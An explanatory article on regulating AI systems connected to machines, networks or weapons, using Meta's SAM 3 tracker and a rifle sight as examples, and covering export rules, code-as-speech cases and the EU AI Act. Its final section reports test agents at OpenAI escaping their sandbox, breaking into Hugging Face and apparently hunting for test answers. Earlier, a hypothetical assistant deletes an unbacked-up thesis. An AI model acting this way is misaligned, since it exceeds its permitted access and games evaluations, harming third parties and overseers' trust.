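# Government controls on AI systems connected to physical machines, networks or weapons

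## What is being regulated: research, models, systems and their connections

Governments can regulate artificial intelligence (AI) at many points between the publication of a research idea and the operation of a finished machine. One recurring proposal would leave research unregulated and impose controls only when software gains the means to move machinery, act on computer networks or use force. Such a rule must specify when controls begin, so it depends on what exists at each stage, who holds it, and what someone must do to take it to the next stage.

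Legislators often write about AI "models" and "systems" without settling the boundary between them. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed academic papers and more than 80 official and technical documents and found the same ambiguity. They offer workable definitions. A model consists of its weights (the numbers it learns in training) and its architecture (how a computer combines those numbers with an input to produce an output). An AI system consists of one or more models, an interface that takes inputs from its surroundings and delivers outputs to them, and the configuration that joins these parts. An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions through tools, such as running code or sending messages, rather than only answering questions. An actuator is a part, such as a motor, valve, brake or trigger, that turns a signal into a physical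 effect.

Sun and colleagues write that "the capacity to act resides in the system, not in the model." For instance, a game-playing model produces a probability for each possible move, and other software makes the move. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, a model also needs further components, such as a user interface, before it becomes a system. However, the OECD, an intergovernmental body whose definitions many laws borrow, wrote in 2022 that models themselves interact with their environments, which Sun and colleagues consider plainly wrong.

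### From a published method to a weapon sight

SAM 3 (Segment Anything Model 3), a video tracker that Meta released in November 2025, is a convenient example because much of its history is public.

*SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for finding and tracking objects in video. Given a short phrase such as "yellow school bus", the software outlines every matching object and keeps a separate identity for each one as it moves. On every new frame, a detector searches for matching objects, a tracker carries forward the outlines from the previous frame, and a further step reconciles the two sets. At this first stage, the only physical product is a text written by researchers.

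Code turns the method into instructions that a computer can run, but it is of limited use alone because the model is still untrained. To train SAM 3, Carion and colleagues used human checkers and other AI models to assemble 5.2 million images labelled with 4 million distinct phrases. Someone with only the paper and the code would have to repeat much of that work.

The weights remove that obstacle. Meta trained the model and posted the resulting file, and the only physical change was that other people now had copies on their disks. Anyone with the file, the code and a suitable processor could then run the tracker. On one data-centre chip, it processes an image containing more than a hundred detected objects in 30 milliseconds, and in video it stays close to real time while following about five objects.

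Meta's *SAM License* (2025) is a private contract in which users agree not to use the code or weights for military purposes or for "the development or use of guns or illegal weapons". Meta can end the agreement only if it learns that a user has broken it, and the user must then delete the files. To download a later version, Meta's *SAM 3.1*, people must log in, share contact details and accept conditions. A third party has already posted a public copy of the original weights, *SAM 3 (Segment Anything with Concepts) checkpoint (mirror)*, which the licence permits if the same terms go with it.

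The next stage is a product. In *New Segment Anything Models Make it Easier to Detect Objects* (2025), Meta announced effects for its video-editing app that apply to a chosen person or object, and a website where anyone can upload a picture and try the model. Meta's engineers built an interface around the model, which makes it an AI system in the sense above. The system's physical effect is to change the pixels on a screen.

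The next addition is a motor that turns in response to what the model detects. Whoever assembles the equipment, rather than Meta, adds it, and the model's weights do not change. *PTZ Tracking (ONVIF)*, from Roboflow, a platform for labelling images and adapting vision models, describes a ready-made software block that steers a motorised security camera. The block accepts object outlines of the general kind that SAM 3 produces and measures how far the object's centre is from the centre of the picture. It then sends the camera a movement command that grows with that distance, with optional corrections for a persistent offset and for overshooting. Commands typically go out every 100 to 500 milliseconds, and the camera stops moving once the object is within about 30 to 100 pixels of the centre. Engineers call this arrangement a control loop. *Control Loop*, a glossary entry from the US National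 Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists the parts as sensors, a controller and actuators, with each change in the world producing new sensor signals.

The "wire" in this case is a form where the installer enters the camera's network address, port, username and password. A connection to a machine and a connection to a network can therefore be the same act, even though they sound like different things in a statute.

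Further such permissions give wider network access. Frigate is an open-source program for home security cameras, with its own tracker. Its *Camera Autotracking* explains how to have a fixed camera's detection trigger a home-automation program that turns a second, motorised camera towards the scene. Giving an agent a tracker as one of its tools is a bigger step. Meta notes that SAM 3 can work alongside language models that also take images, so that users can make longer and more complicated requests. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes an agent system as at least one generative model (one that produces text or other content) plus "scaffolding" software that equips it with tools. NIST limited its inquiry to agents that can change "external state", meaning they can make persistent changes outside themselves. Almost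 nothing physical happens on site when an administrator grants such access, because the effects occur on whatever machines the account can reach.

The last stage is a weapon. SMASH, a rifle-mounted sight from the weapons manufacturer Smart Shooter, uses image processing to find a target in the field of view and draws a box around it, the defence publisher Janes reports. The shooter then selects and locks the target with a switch. The physical change to the rifle is a special pistol grip that lets it fire only when the shot lines up, according to Military.com's *This 'Guaranteed Hit' Tech Could Be Added to Army’s Next-Gen Squad Weapon* (2020). SMASH was on the market years before SAM 3, so it began with other software, but both find an object in a moving picture and keep track of it. Armies have bought SMASH, including the US Army, which bought a version for shooting down small drones.

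Builders do not have to go through these stages in order. A manufacturer could use downloaded model weights in a weapon sight without first developing a consumer product.

### Advice, approval and direct command

How much a connection matters depends on what a person must do before the software's output takes effect. The software may give advice that a person carries out, as when it draws a box around an intruder on a screen and a guard turns the camera with a joystick. It may prepare a command that a person must approve, so that the camera turns when the guard presses a button. Or it may execute the command directly, so that the camera follows the intruder without any action by the guard.

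The motor and the model can be identical in all three cases. Automatic tracking in Frigate is off by default, and the owner can turn it on in the settings or by sending a message over the network, and might do so only at night. The software may therefore only give advice during the day but control the camera directly at night, with no visible change to the equipment. This is a problem for any law that classifies devices at the point of sale.

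Engineers have long used finer scales. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them from a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remote-controlled undersea work to the car industry's levels of driving automation. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels for software agents, named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator directs the work throughout, while an observer can only watch. When the user is an approver, the agent asks for permission only in specified risky situations and otherwise proceeds alone. One product can thus contain both approval and direct command, and a regulator who wanted to require human approval would have to list the actions that need it.

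Feng and colleagues also distinguish an agent's autonomy from what it is able to do. An agent that can use only a calculator may run all day without supervision, so it has high autonomy but can do very little. An agent with access to many tools can do more, but has less autonomy if it asks before using them. They treat autonomy as a design decision, so a more capable model does not automatically come with less supervision.

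The rifle sight shows how hard classification can be. In a version for use against drones, according to Smart Shooter, the user locks the target, then pulls and holds the trigger until the system calculates a probable hit and releases the round. The user has approved both the target and the shot, but the computer times the shot. Such details also affect whether something counts as an autonomous weapon system, which US policy defines as a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

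### What a state can do

Governments mostly use five tools to control dangerous products, and a state could in principle apply any of them at any stage, from the research paper to the finished rifle. The table uses invented rules for cameras to show how the tools differ.

| Tool | What the state does | When it takes effect | A rule for the motorised camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | Forbids making, selling, owning or using something | Before any use, with no permit available | Nobody may let software steer a camera to follow people in the street |
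| Licence | Forbids an activity except to those with permission | Before the activity, after an official's decision | An installer needs a permit to connect a tracker to a street camera |
| Safety duty | Allows the activity but sets requirements for it | During design and for as long as the product is in use | The maker must include a manual stop and a log of movements |
| Pre-use review | Requires someone to assess a particular system | Before first use, and often again after a major change | An assessor tests each installation before the owner switches it on |
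| Liability after harm | Makes someone pay compensation or face punishment | After the damage | The owner compensates a person whom the camera followed unlawfully |

Liability gives builders the most freedom at the outset, but it works only if a victim or prosecutor can find the person responsible and if money or punishment is an adequate response to the harm. The other tools apply earlier, so the state must decide with less information.

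Which stage a government regulates matters as much as which tool it uses. Sun and colleagues recount a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, of producing obscene material. The court blamed the developers rather than the underlying model, because components they had added elicited the obscene output. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority barred ChatGPT over how OpenAI had collected and processed personal data, then let it return after the company added disclosures. That remedy changed the service, but any personal data the model's weights had absorbed in training may have stayed there.

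Regulators also have less to write rules about at earlier stages. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, observe that a general-purpose model can be used for many tasks and its maker does not fix its final use, so regulators can measure little except technical properties such as its size and the computing power behind it. They take this as a reason to regulate uses. SAM 3 performs a much narrower task than a chatbot, but its final use is just as open. Roboflow suggests its camera block for filming athletes, watching birds and following intruders.

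### Safety rules and non-proliferation rules

The invented camera rules above are all domestic safety rules, which govern how people build and use a thing inside the state's own territory. Non-proliferation rules are meant to limit who else obtains it. The term comes from efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. For ordinary weapons, governments usually require an export licence, a permit needed before a listed item goes abroad. A licence can serve either purpose, so the word "licence" alone is not enough to tell which kind of rule it is.

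The aims of safety regulation and export control can conflict. A rifle sight that never releases a round at the wrong moment would be safer, but that reliability would also make it more useful to a hostile army, giving officials more reason to restrict its export.

They also differ in whether a failure can be corrected. If a camera maker discovers that its product swings into people's heads, it can send out a software update or recall the units. A state that has let a technology spread may be unable to reverse this, and with software it usually can't. A factory must build a rifle sight and somebody must carry it across a border, where a customs officer can stop it, whereas model weights are a file that can be sent over the internet. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), nobody can recall weights once a developer has released them.

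Keeping a model's weights secret helps only until someone else publishes an equivalent model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026) reports estimates that models with freely downloadable weights trail the most advanced ones by 3 to 12 months, depending on the ability. If that gap persists, secrecy alone would keep most abilities scarce for a year at most. Motors, gun parts and network permissions do not spread in this way, which is one reason to consider controlling a model's connection to them instead of the model itself.

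A government that takes this route has to work out where it can draw the line. The decisive step may be entering a password or ticking a box, and the person who does it may have no contact with the model's developer. The government also has to consider what states have managed to control beyond such a line, when the item is a weapon, or part of one, that other countries want.

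## The argument for regulating uses and leaving research free

Oren Etzioni's *Should AI Technology Be Regulated?* (2018), a short opinion piece in *Communications of the ACM*, proposes that governments regulate applications of AI in areas such as transport, medicine and politics, but leave AI research alone. Etzioni, a computer scientist, gives three main reasons. First, research goes on in every country and every leading technology company, so a country that restricted its own research would fall behind. Second, AI is very hard to define, since the term once meant chess machines and now covers parts of cars and medical devices. Third, regulation is blunt and slow, and could easily stifle useful work.

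Etzioni proposes five guidelines for AI applications instead of rules on research. The first is "Don't weaponize AI", which covers cyberweapons. Another makes whoever owns, operates or builds an AI system responsible for what it does. If a driverless car crashes, its owner is responsible at first, and the manufacturer shares the blame if a defect contributed. The other three require AI systems to disclose that they are not human, keep confidential information private and avoid adding to existing bias. Existing agencies would apply the guidelines, because Etzioni thinks a single AI regulator would probably be unworkable.

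Etzioni's line is not quite the one between software and machinery. The guidelines cover chatbots and loan-scoring programs, which never move anything, and the ban on weapons applies to creating them as well as using them. A rule that began only when software gained control of machines, networks or weapons would leave more unregulated, so it needs a stronger defence. That defence has four premises:

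1. Serious harm requires an effect in the world, which software alone does not have.
2. Somebody can identify the point where software gains the means to cause that effect.
3. Acting at that point is early enough to prevent the harm.
4. Controls on research would cost more than they prevent.

Etzioni argues mostly for the last of these and largely takes the rest for granted.

### Serious harm requires an effect in the world

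An AI model stored on a disk does no physical harm by itself, but people can cause harm by acting on its output. For example, if a chatbot explains how to grow a dangerous virus, the reader can do all the physical work without the chatbot controlling any machine.

Good Science Project's *Regulating “AI” Is Confusing* (2024) argues that "written instructions aren't the chokepoint" for biological weapons, because detailed laboratory protocols are already online and a would-be terrorist with no training or laboratory can't carry them out. On this view, the state should control dangerous materials rather than what people read. US federal law already forbids people to possess or transport listed agents such as Ebola virus, ricin and smallpox virus, with narrow exceptions for research.

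Wang and colleagues reach a more cautious conclusion by following what they call the risk chain. A bioweapon starts as an intention and becomes an idea, then data (such as a pathogen's genome), then a living agent that somebody must culture, test and disperse. Text helps mostly with the early steps. The later ones still require materials, equipment and skill, so governments can screen orders, license researchers and enforce laboratory security. However, AI might weaken these barriers by merging several steps into one, making the work faster and cheaper, or finding a way to make a weapon from ordinary ingredients. The last possibility is the most difficult for regulation that covers only the physical steps, because controls on listed materials don't prevent someone from making a weapon with unlisted ones.

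In October 2024, Good Science Project thought it "almost inconceivable" that a language model would make any difference, but such a judgement depends on the models available at the time. By June 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) listed biological misuse and cyber offence among the worrying abilities emerging in AI systems. OpenAI's claim is not conclusive, because the company has an interest in how Congress writes the rules and describing AI as dangerous can also make its products seem more powerful.

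Computer attacks are a harder case for this argument than pathogens. A working program for breaking into a network is only text until somebody runs it, and running it requires no laboratory or controlled ingredients. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote that the announced cyber capabilities of Mythos, an Anthropic model, moved her to support a federal AI bill. Defenders of regulating uses rather than research can fairly point out that breaking into computers is already a crime, but prosecution does little about attackers in countries that will not extradite them.

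A state can therefore safely ignore what people learn from software only if they still need something else to do serious harm and the state can control that other thing.

### Somebody can identify the point of connection

Whether this holds depends on the kind of model. Wang and colleagues define a task-specific model as one that developers build to predict a particular outcome, such as whether a borrower will repay. The developers train it on past cases with known outcomes, often working closely with the customer, so both sides know what it is for. An evaluator can set aside some of those cases, count how many the model gets right, and expect another evaluator to get the same result.

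Developers train a general-purpose language model to fill in missing words in huge amounts of text, a task no customer wants done. Other companies can then use further training or written instructions to adapt the model to anything from writing children's stories to screening job applicants, without the original developer knowing. Tests of the model's general abilities are a poor guide to how it will perform in any of these jobs.

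In 2018 most commercial AI was task-specific, like the driverless car, Etzioni's main example, which has a manufacturer, an owner and a safety regulator. Another of Etzioni's examples does not fit that category well. Somebody asks an assistant to reduce the use of a hard disk by 20%, and it deletes a PhD thesis that the owner has not yet backed up. With today's agents, a user can create that risk in a few minutes by granting access to a folder. The agent is not sold as a product for deleting files, and no agency would learn of the connection until something went wrong, if at all.

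*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) identifies a related problem in the EU's AI Act, which attaches duties to models and systems on the assumption that their risks can be identified and attributed to particular parties. But an agent's risks depend on how it operates in practice, several parties share responsibility for it, and regulators lack the capacity to monitor it. Sun and colleagues warn that an unclear boundary between model and system can put duties on the wrong party or leave them unassigned.

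One reply is that the law can assign duties to whoever makes a connection, so officials do not have to find each one. Wang and colleagues note that under the AI Act, a business that substantially modifies a system or changes its purpose becomes a provider, with a provider's obligations. In product liability, an injured person can hold everyone in the chain of sale liable and leave the court to divide the damages among them.

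This works less well when the parts do not stay separate. Courts normally hold a component's supplier liable only if the component was defective or the supplier helped integrate it in a way that made the finished product defective. A brake remains a distinct part after a car maker fits it, but Wang and colleagues argue that once a second company has retrained a model and a third has built it into an application, nobody can cleanly separate their contributions, and lawsuits become longer and more expensive. A hobbyist who connects a model to a motor may also have no insurance and may not know that the law now treats them as a manufacturer.

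The premise is therefore fairly reliable for machines that companies sell in quantity, such as cars and medical devices, where somebody has to design and build the connection. It is much weaker for permissions that individual users grant on their own computers.

### Acting at the connection is early enough

Regulating only uses is difficult if a model's weights are already public. A government can forbid its own residents to connect a downloaded model to a weapon, but foreign armies can download the same file. Defenders of this approach have a good answer for models that are already out, which is that restricting research would also come too late and only the connection can still be controlled.

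That answer does not cover a model that its developer has not yet released. The objection is an argument for controlling release, a step that Etzioni's division into research and applications leaves out. A government could let a company study a model freely and still stop it from publishing the model's weights.

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Scherer, 2016) gives reasons why law that acts only after an injury may fail. One is that the harm may be hard to foresee. C-Path, a program for analysing breast cancer samples, found that the tissue around a tumour predicted patients' outcomes better than the cancer cells did, contrary to medical opinion at the time. Designers want surprises of this kind. But if a system keeps learning after its sale and does something surprising and harmful, a court may decide that the designer could not have foreseen it, and the victim may get no compensation.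 Another reason is that people may be unable to control a system in time to prevent harm. Trading programs already bought and sold shares within nanoseconds, too fast for anyone to step in, and in the "flash crash" of 2010 their interaction had a massive economic impact in a very short time. Share trades can at least in theory be reversed, but a physical injury such as a crushed hand cannot.

These points are strong objections to relying on lawsuits but weaker objections to regulating the connection, since a state can require a licence or a safety review before anyone switches the system on. For some harms, even that may be too late. Wang and colleagues point out that nuclear regulators control access to the materials and set detailed rules for the plants because nobody can undo the contamination.

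Regulating earlier also has a timing problem, because an AI system can gain abilities after its model is released. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, describe three ways this can happen while the underlying model stays the same. The system's operator can give it more computing power at the time of use, add software such as tools, or combine it with restricted assets that other users do not have. An official who tests the model before release may miss all of these gains, including abilities that appear only when the system is connected to a machine, network or weapon. A check at that later point, however, cannot stop copies of the model that have already been released.

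### Controls on research cost more than they prevent

Scherer's article supplies much of the evidence for this premise, and some against it. The great hazards of the twentieth century, such as nuclear plants and toxic chemicals, needed expensive sites with workers on them, so regulators had little trouble finding out who was responsible and where. Scherer describes AI development as potentially different in four ways:

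- It can be discreet, needing little visible infrastructure.
- It can be diffuse, with collaborators far apart.
- It can be discrete, meaning that people design the components separately and never coordinate.
- It can be opaque, so that outsiders cannot see how the result works.

His example is scikit-learn, a free library of machine-learning code. By April 2015 its users had made more than 18,000 changes to it. On one day that month, nine people from at least four countries made nineteen changes, and some of them gave no location. A country that tried to police such work would mostly police its own residents, and firms could move their projects abroad.

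Those facts also make rules on use harder to enforce. If dozens of strangers wrote the parts of a system that injures someone, a court will struggle to decide whom to blame. Scherer also doubted that AI would remain a cottage industry. Google had paid $500 million in 2014 for DeepMind, a British AI company, and large firms had more money, staff and computing power than any individual developer. He expected the most important advances to come from companies that regulators could easily identify.

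For the most advanced models, that expectation has held up well. According to Wang and colleagues, training a large general-purpose model takes roughly 100 times as much computing power as training earlier systems did, and only a few companies supply such models. Senators negotiating a bill in September 2026 wanted it to cover the models with the most advanced capabilities. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report that named three US companies with such models: Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Inspectors could visit these three companies in a week, but they could not visit every hospital, farm, police force and household that might connect a model to a machine, network or weapon.

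Policing research at the frontier would be cheaper than policing uses everywhere, but the useful work it prevented would probably be a larger loss. The venture capital firm a16z calls regulating development "a bank shot" because it is an indirect way to prevent misuse. A government that wants less fraud, for example, can prosecute fraudsters, or it can ask everyone who builds a tool to assess whether a fraudster might use it. The firm argues that audits and impact assessments burden startups most because they have less money and time than their large competitors. According to the notes for one of its podcasts, uncertainty about the rules also discourages open-source releases and pushes American developers towards Chinese open models.

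The firm invests in startups, so it has a financial interest in protecting them. Fraud is also a convenient example, because money can usually repair the losses and offenders may fear prison. The argument is harder to apply to an engineered pandemic, where the expected benefit of prevention might be large even if an attack is unlikely. A proper comparison of the two sides would require an estimate of how much harm controls on research prevent, and no one has a good one.

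Compliance may also get cheaper. *Beyond Training* (2026) includes O'Keefe and Frazier's proposal for "automatability triggers", under which a rule takes effect only once AI can do enough of the compliance work to bring the cost down to an acceptable level. This would ease the burden of both kinds of rule, but it would delay protection until the software was ready.

The argument for leaving research free looks strong for university research and small models, where controls would burden many people and probably prevent little harm. It looks doubtful for the few companies training the largest models. Much of the disagreement arises because "research" covers both, and people have different laboratories in mind.

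### Drawing the line by use, capability or effect

Lawmakers and companies currently favour three lines between what is allowed and what is restricted. A use line depends on what someone does with a system. A capability line depends on what the model can do, regardless of anyone's intent. An effect line depends on the harm that a maker or operator should have foreseen.

| Line | Who favours it | A case it handles badly |
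|---|---|---|
| Use | Etzioni, a16z, Good Science Project and, with exceptions, Wang and colleagues | A model that helps someone design a pathogen from unlisted materials |
| Capability | OpenAI; senators who want a power to block unsafe models | A small object tracker in a rifle sight |
| Foreseeable effect | Senators who want a duty of care; the EU in its machinery and product liability rules | A general-purpose model that a stranger adapts in an unexpected way |

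Governments find rules on use the easiest to write into law. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts 127 prohibitions, concentrated in manipulation, children's safety, and human rights and justice. In those fields existing law already forbids the conduct, identifies whom it binds and provides a way to enforce it, so legislators need only amend it. Bans based on capability have no such precedent and cluster in a handful of places. This is evidence that use rules are convenient to pass, but it doesn't show that they prevent more harm.

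A US bill can appear to regulate uses and leave research free without doing so. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act in June 2026. It would stop states from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years but let them regulate deployment and use, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. *Free to Build*, an AI Central newsletter article, took this draft and two other texts from the same fortnight to mean that Washington would leave AI development to developers.

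Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would move authority over AI development from the states to the federal government, and research at the largest companies would still be regulated. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who supports the draft, praised it in a statement published by Obernolte's office for creating "a clear national standard for how AI models are developed". In July, Obernolte and Trahan followed the draft with the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill for federal oversight of both the development and the deployment of frontier AI. Its requirements include independent audits and incident reports, and they vary with the size of the developer, according to Capitol Releases.

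OpenAI has called for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation". An executive order of June 2026 also targets capability, but it is voluntary. It asks developers to submit their most capable models for government cybersecurity tests, which can last up to 30 days before release (Insurance Journal, 2026). Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, would regulate frontier models like nuclear weapons and airplanes, according to *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line* (Gioino, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders's position is the furthest from Etzioni's. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that his bill would permanently outlaw superintelligence and set up a federal department to police the industry.

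Regulating AI by capability requires a way to measure it, and legislators have often used computing power as a substitute. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A California bill, which the governor vetoed, set its threshold at 10^26 operations and a cost of $100 million. Good Science Project compares this approach to policing wire fraud by how much electricity an office building uses. It notes that a version of Meta's Llama model took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, above the EU threshold, and sees no sign that the model could cause a catastrophe. Developers can also design around a technical threshold. Wang and colleagues give the example of the EU's rules on genetically modified crops, which focused on one laboratory technique, recombinant DNA. Seed producers turned to causing random mutations with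 chemicals and radiation, and these methods may be as risky or riskier.

Regulators could test abilities directly, and Pacchiardi and colleagues, also cited in *Beyond Training*, propose doing so across four cognitive domains. But better tests would not fix the main weakness of a capability threshold for weapons, which is that a narrow model can find and follow a target for a rifle sight even if it would fail every test of general ability.

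**Foreseeable effect.** The EU's Machinery Regulation and revised Product Liability Directive already require manufacturers to account for foreseeable misuse. *Beyond Tools and Persons* (2026) considers this approach well suited to machines with limited reach and traceable faults. The senators' draft would extend it to AI developers by requiring them to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The senators have discussed letting the commerce secretary ask for proof of reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Their draft also includes the power to block a model, so it regulates by capability as well as by foreseeable effect. A duty of care could easily lead to vague standards and open-ended liability. *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Crossan,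 Franco and Serafino, 2026) reports that the White House's non-binding framework, published in March 2026, cautions Congress against both.

Foreseeability is also hard to apply as a test for general-purpose technology. Wang and colleagues observe that courts do not hold telephone makers liable for crimes that people plan by phone, since telephones have so many lawful uses. Meta's video tracker is a harder case because its licence prohibits military use and gun-making, so Meta could hardly claim that it had not foreseen those uses. If foresight alone made a developer liable, lawyers would advise leaving that clause out. A duty to take reasonable steps avoids this incentive because the clause would count as a step, although a weak one once anybody can download the weights.

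Wang and colleagues would regulate a technology's design only as a last resort, when three conditions hold: rules on use are impractical; the harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology; and the benefits of the restriction outweigh its drawbacks. The rifle sight fails the first condition domestically, because a government can regulate the sight without regulating the tracker. A model that could guide a novice to a new pathogen made from ordinary ingredients might meet all three, because the pathogen would already exist by the time there was a use to regulate.

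## Where research ends in law

University laboratories and the companies training the largest models both describe their work as research, so a law that exempts research has to define it. Under US export rules, what counts as research depends mostly on whether the researchers are free to publish. Under the EU's AI Act, it depends on the purpose of the work and whether a product has reached the market. In the summer of 2026, AI agents being tested at two companies broke into other organisations' computers, and lawyers disagree about whether the law protects such tests as research.

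### Freedom to publish in the United States

In the early 1980s, American officials worried that the Soviet bloc was using Western research to improve its weapons. The government used export rules and a 1981 amendment to the Atomic Energy Act to keep dozens of unclassified papers out of conferences where foreigners were present, according to the magazine Physics Today. Several professional societies protested. In 1982 the Defense Department and the National Science Foundation sponsored a study by the National Academy of Sciences. The study found that a good deal of technology had reached the Soviet Union, but that little of it had come through universities or open publication.

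In September 1985 the Reagan administration adopted National Security Decision Directive 189, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, which states that "to the maximum extent possible, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted". Fundamental research means basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly, as opposed to proprietary research and industrial development, design and production. If national security requires control of federally funded work, the agency funding it must classify the results, and should consider this before it awards the grant. The directive allows almost no restrictions on unclassified science.

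The protection has gaps. An agency can review a project already under way and classify it, which Physics Today called a loophole. The directive also makes an exception for restrictions in "applicable U.S. Statutes", which include export control law, so researchers need a separate exclusion in the export rules.

Those rules are the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies to dual-use items, meaning goods, software or technology with both civilian and military uses. They affect laboratories because showing controlled technology to a foreign student in the United States can count as an export to that student's country. Two exclusions remove most academic science from the regulations.

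Under section 734.7, unclassified technology or software falls outside the regulations once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", for example in a library, at an open conference or on a public website. Authors who intend to publish can also send drafts to co-authors, editors, reviewers and conference organisers, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2018). Published encryption software can remain subject to the regulations unless it meets extra conditions.

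Section 734.8, BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, excludes the results of such research from export controls even before publication, as long as they are "intended to be published". According to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, work intended for publication qualifies even if no journal ever accepts it. The definition of fundamental research is close to the one in Directive 189, but adds the condition that the researchers "have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons".

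Suppose a university team trains a model to track small drones, using flight data from a defence company. The results stay exempt from the regulations if the company may review the draft only to check that it does not reveal that data, or if publication is briefly delayed to file a patent. But if the contract lets the company veto publication for other reasons, the team has accepted a restriction, and the results fall under the regulations until the restriction ends.

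The University of Hawaii warns in its guidance that the company's data may remain controlled throughout, because the exclusion covers what research produces and not what goes into it. The exclusion also doesn't cover controlled equipment or research outside the United States, according to the University of South Florida's *Resources for SRAs*. Even when the regulations apply, whether the team needs a licence depends on the item, the destination and the user.

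Companies can use the exclusion too. A note to section 734.8 covers any "researcher, institution or company" that decides to keep its results restricted, and implies that one that publishes them is treated like a university. The weights of SAM 3, Meta's video tracker, probably became published software when Meta posted them for people to download and pass on, although lawyers could dispute this because the licence bans military use. Oddly, a developer that keeps its weights secret because it considers the model dangerous gets no such protection.

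Exempting published files makes sense for export control, since requiring a licence achieves little when any foreign army can already download the file. It would be a poor safety rule, because it favours publication, the one step that nobody can reverse.

### Source code as speech

The US Constitution may protect publication even where the regulations do not. In the 1990s the government treated strong encryption software as a munition, and two academics sued. Daniel Bernstein, then a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method called Snuffle as a paper and as source code, the form of a program that people write and read. The State Department told him he needed a licence.

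In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court ruled two to one for Bernstein. The majority held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, and that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint, a rule that makes people get official permission before they speak. Officials had almost unlimited discretion to refuse a licence, and applicants could not get prompt court review. The dissenting judge saw source code mainly as a way to make a computer do something.

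The court withdrew the ruling and agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel, but the government relaxed the encryption rules in January 2000, before that hearing took place.

*Junger v. Daley* (2000) is the more durable precedent. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. Officials told him he could export a printed textbook chapter containing such code without a licence, but would need one for the electronic version. Another federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. But because code also does things when run, the court said the government can regulate it if the rule serves an important interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. The judges sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the encryption rules met that standard.

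Neither case settles much about model weights. Programmers read source code to learn how a method works, but nobody learns much by reading billions of weights. Weights may be closer to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, on which the *Bernstein* judges expressly gave no opinion. A research paper and its training code have a much stronger claim to protection as speech, though even for these *Junger* leaves room for a narrow licensing rule aimed at code with dangerous effects. The right to publish a program also doesn't include the right to run it on somebody else's computer.

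### Purpose and timing in the AI Act

The AI Act is a product safety law, so its research exclusions have little to do with publication. Article 2(6), as quoted by the law firm Hannes Snellman, excludes AI systems and models that exist "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" that takes place before a developer places the system or model on the market or puts it into service. This second exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, according to ETO Agora, a database of AI laws. A separate exclusion covers exclusively military systems.

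The word "sole" makes Article 2(6) narrow. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) argues that the article exempts a system only if it was both built and used exclusively for science. Recital 25, an explanatory paragraph in the Act (reproduced by AI Act Explorer), contrasts scientific research with "product-oriented research", which gets only the temporary exemption in Article 2(8). A company testing a model it hopes to sell would therefore have trouble relying on Article 2(6).

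But the Act defines neither kind of research, and a company could cite EU data protection law, which treats applied and privately funded research as scientific.

Article 2(8) is broader, but its protection ends once a system is put into service. That includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union", so Pistillo argues that the protection can end when a company starts using the system internally. This may happen long before the public sees it. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it.

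Pistillo treats this as an open question, and parts of the Act support the opposite view. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Under another recital, the duties for models should not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* describes the exemption more simply, as covering research, development and prototyping before release.

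The limit for real-world testing is easiest to apply to machines. The Act defines this testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or other simulated environment, and it sets conditions for trials of systems it classes as high-risk. A company that sends a prototype delivery robot down a public pavement is clearly testing in the real world. The definition is based on the assumption that the developer chose to leave the laboratory.

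### The test incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well AI models could attack computer systems. Its agents left the isolated test environment, compromised part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The intrusion involved about 700 agents and lasted roughly two and a half days, according to the legal complaint summarised in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said that the agents accessed five customer datasets and were apparently looking for the answers to the test.

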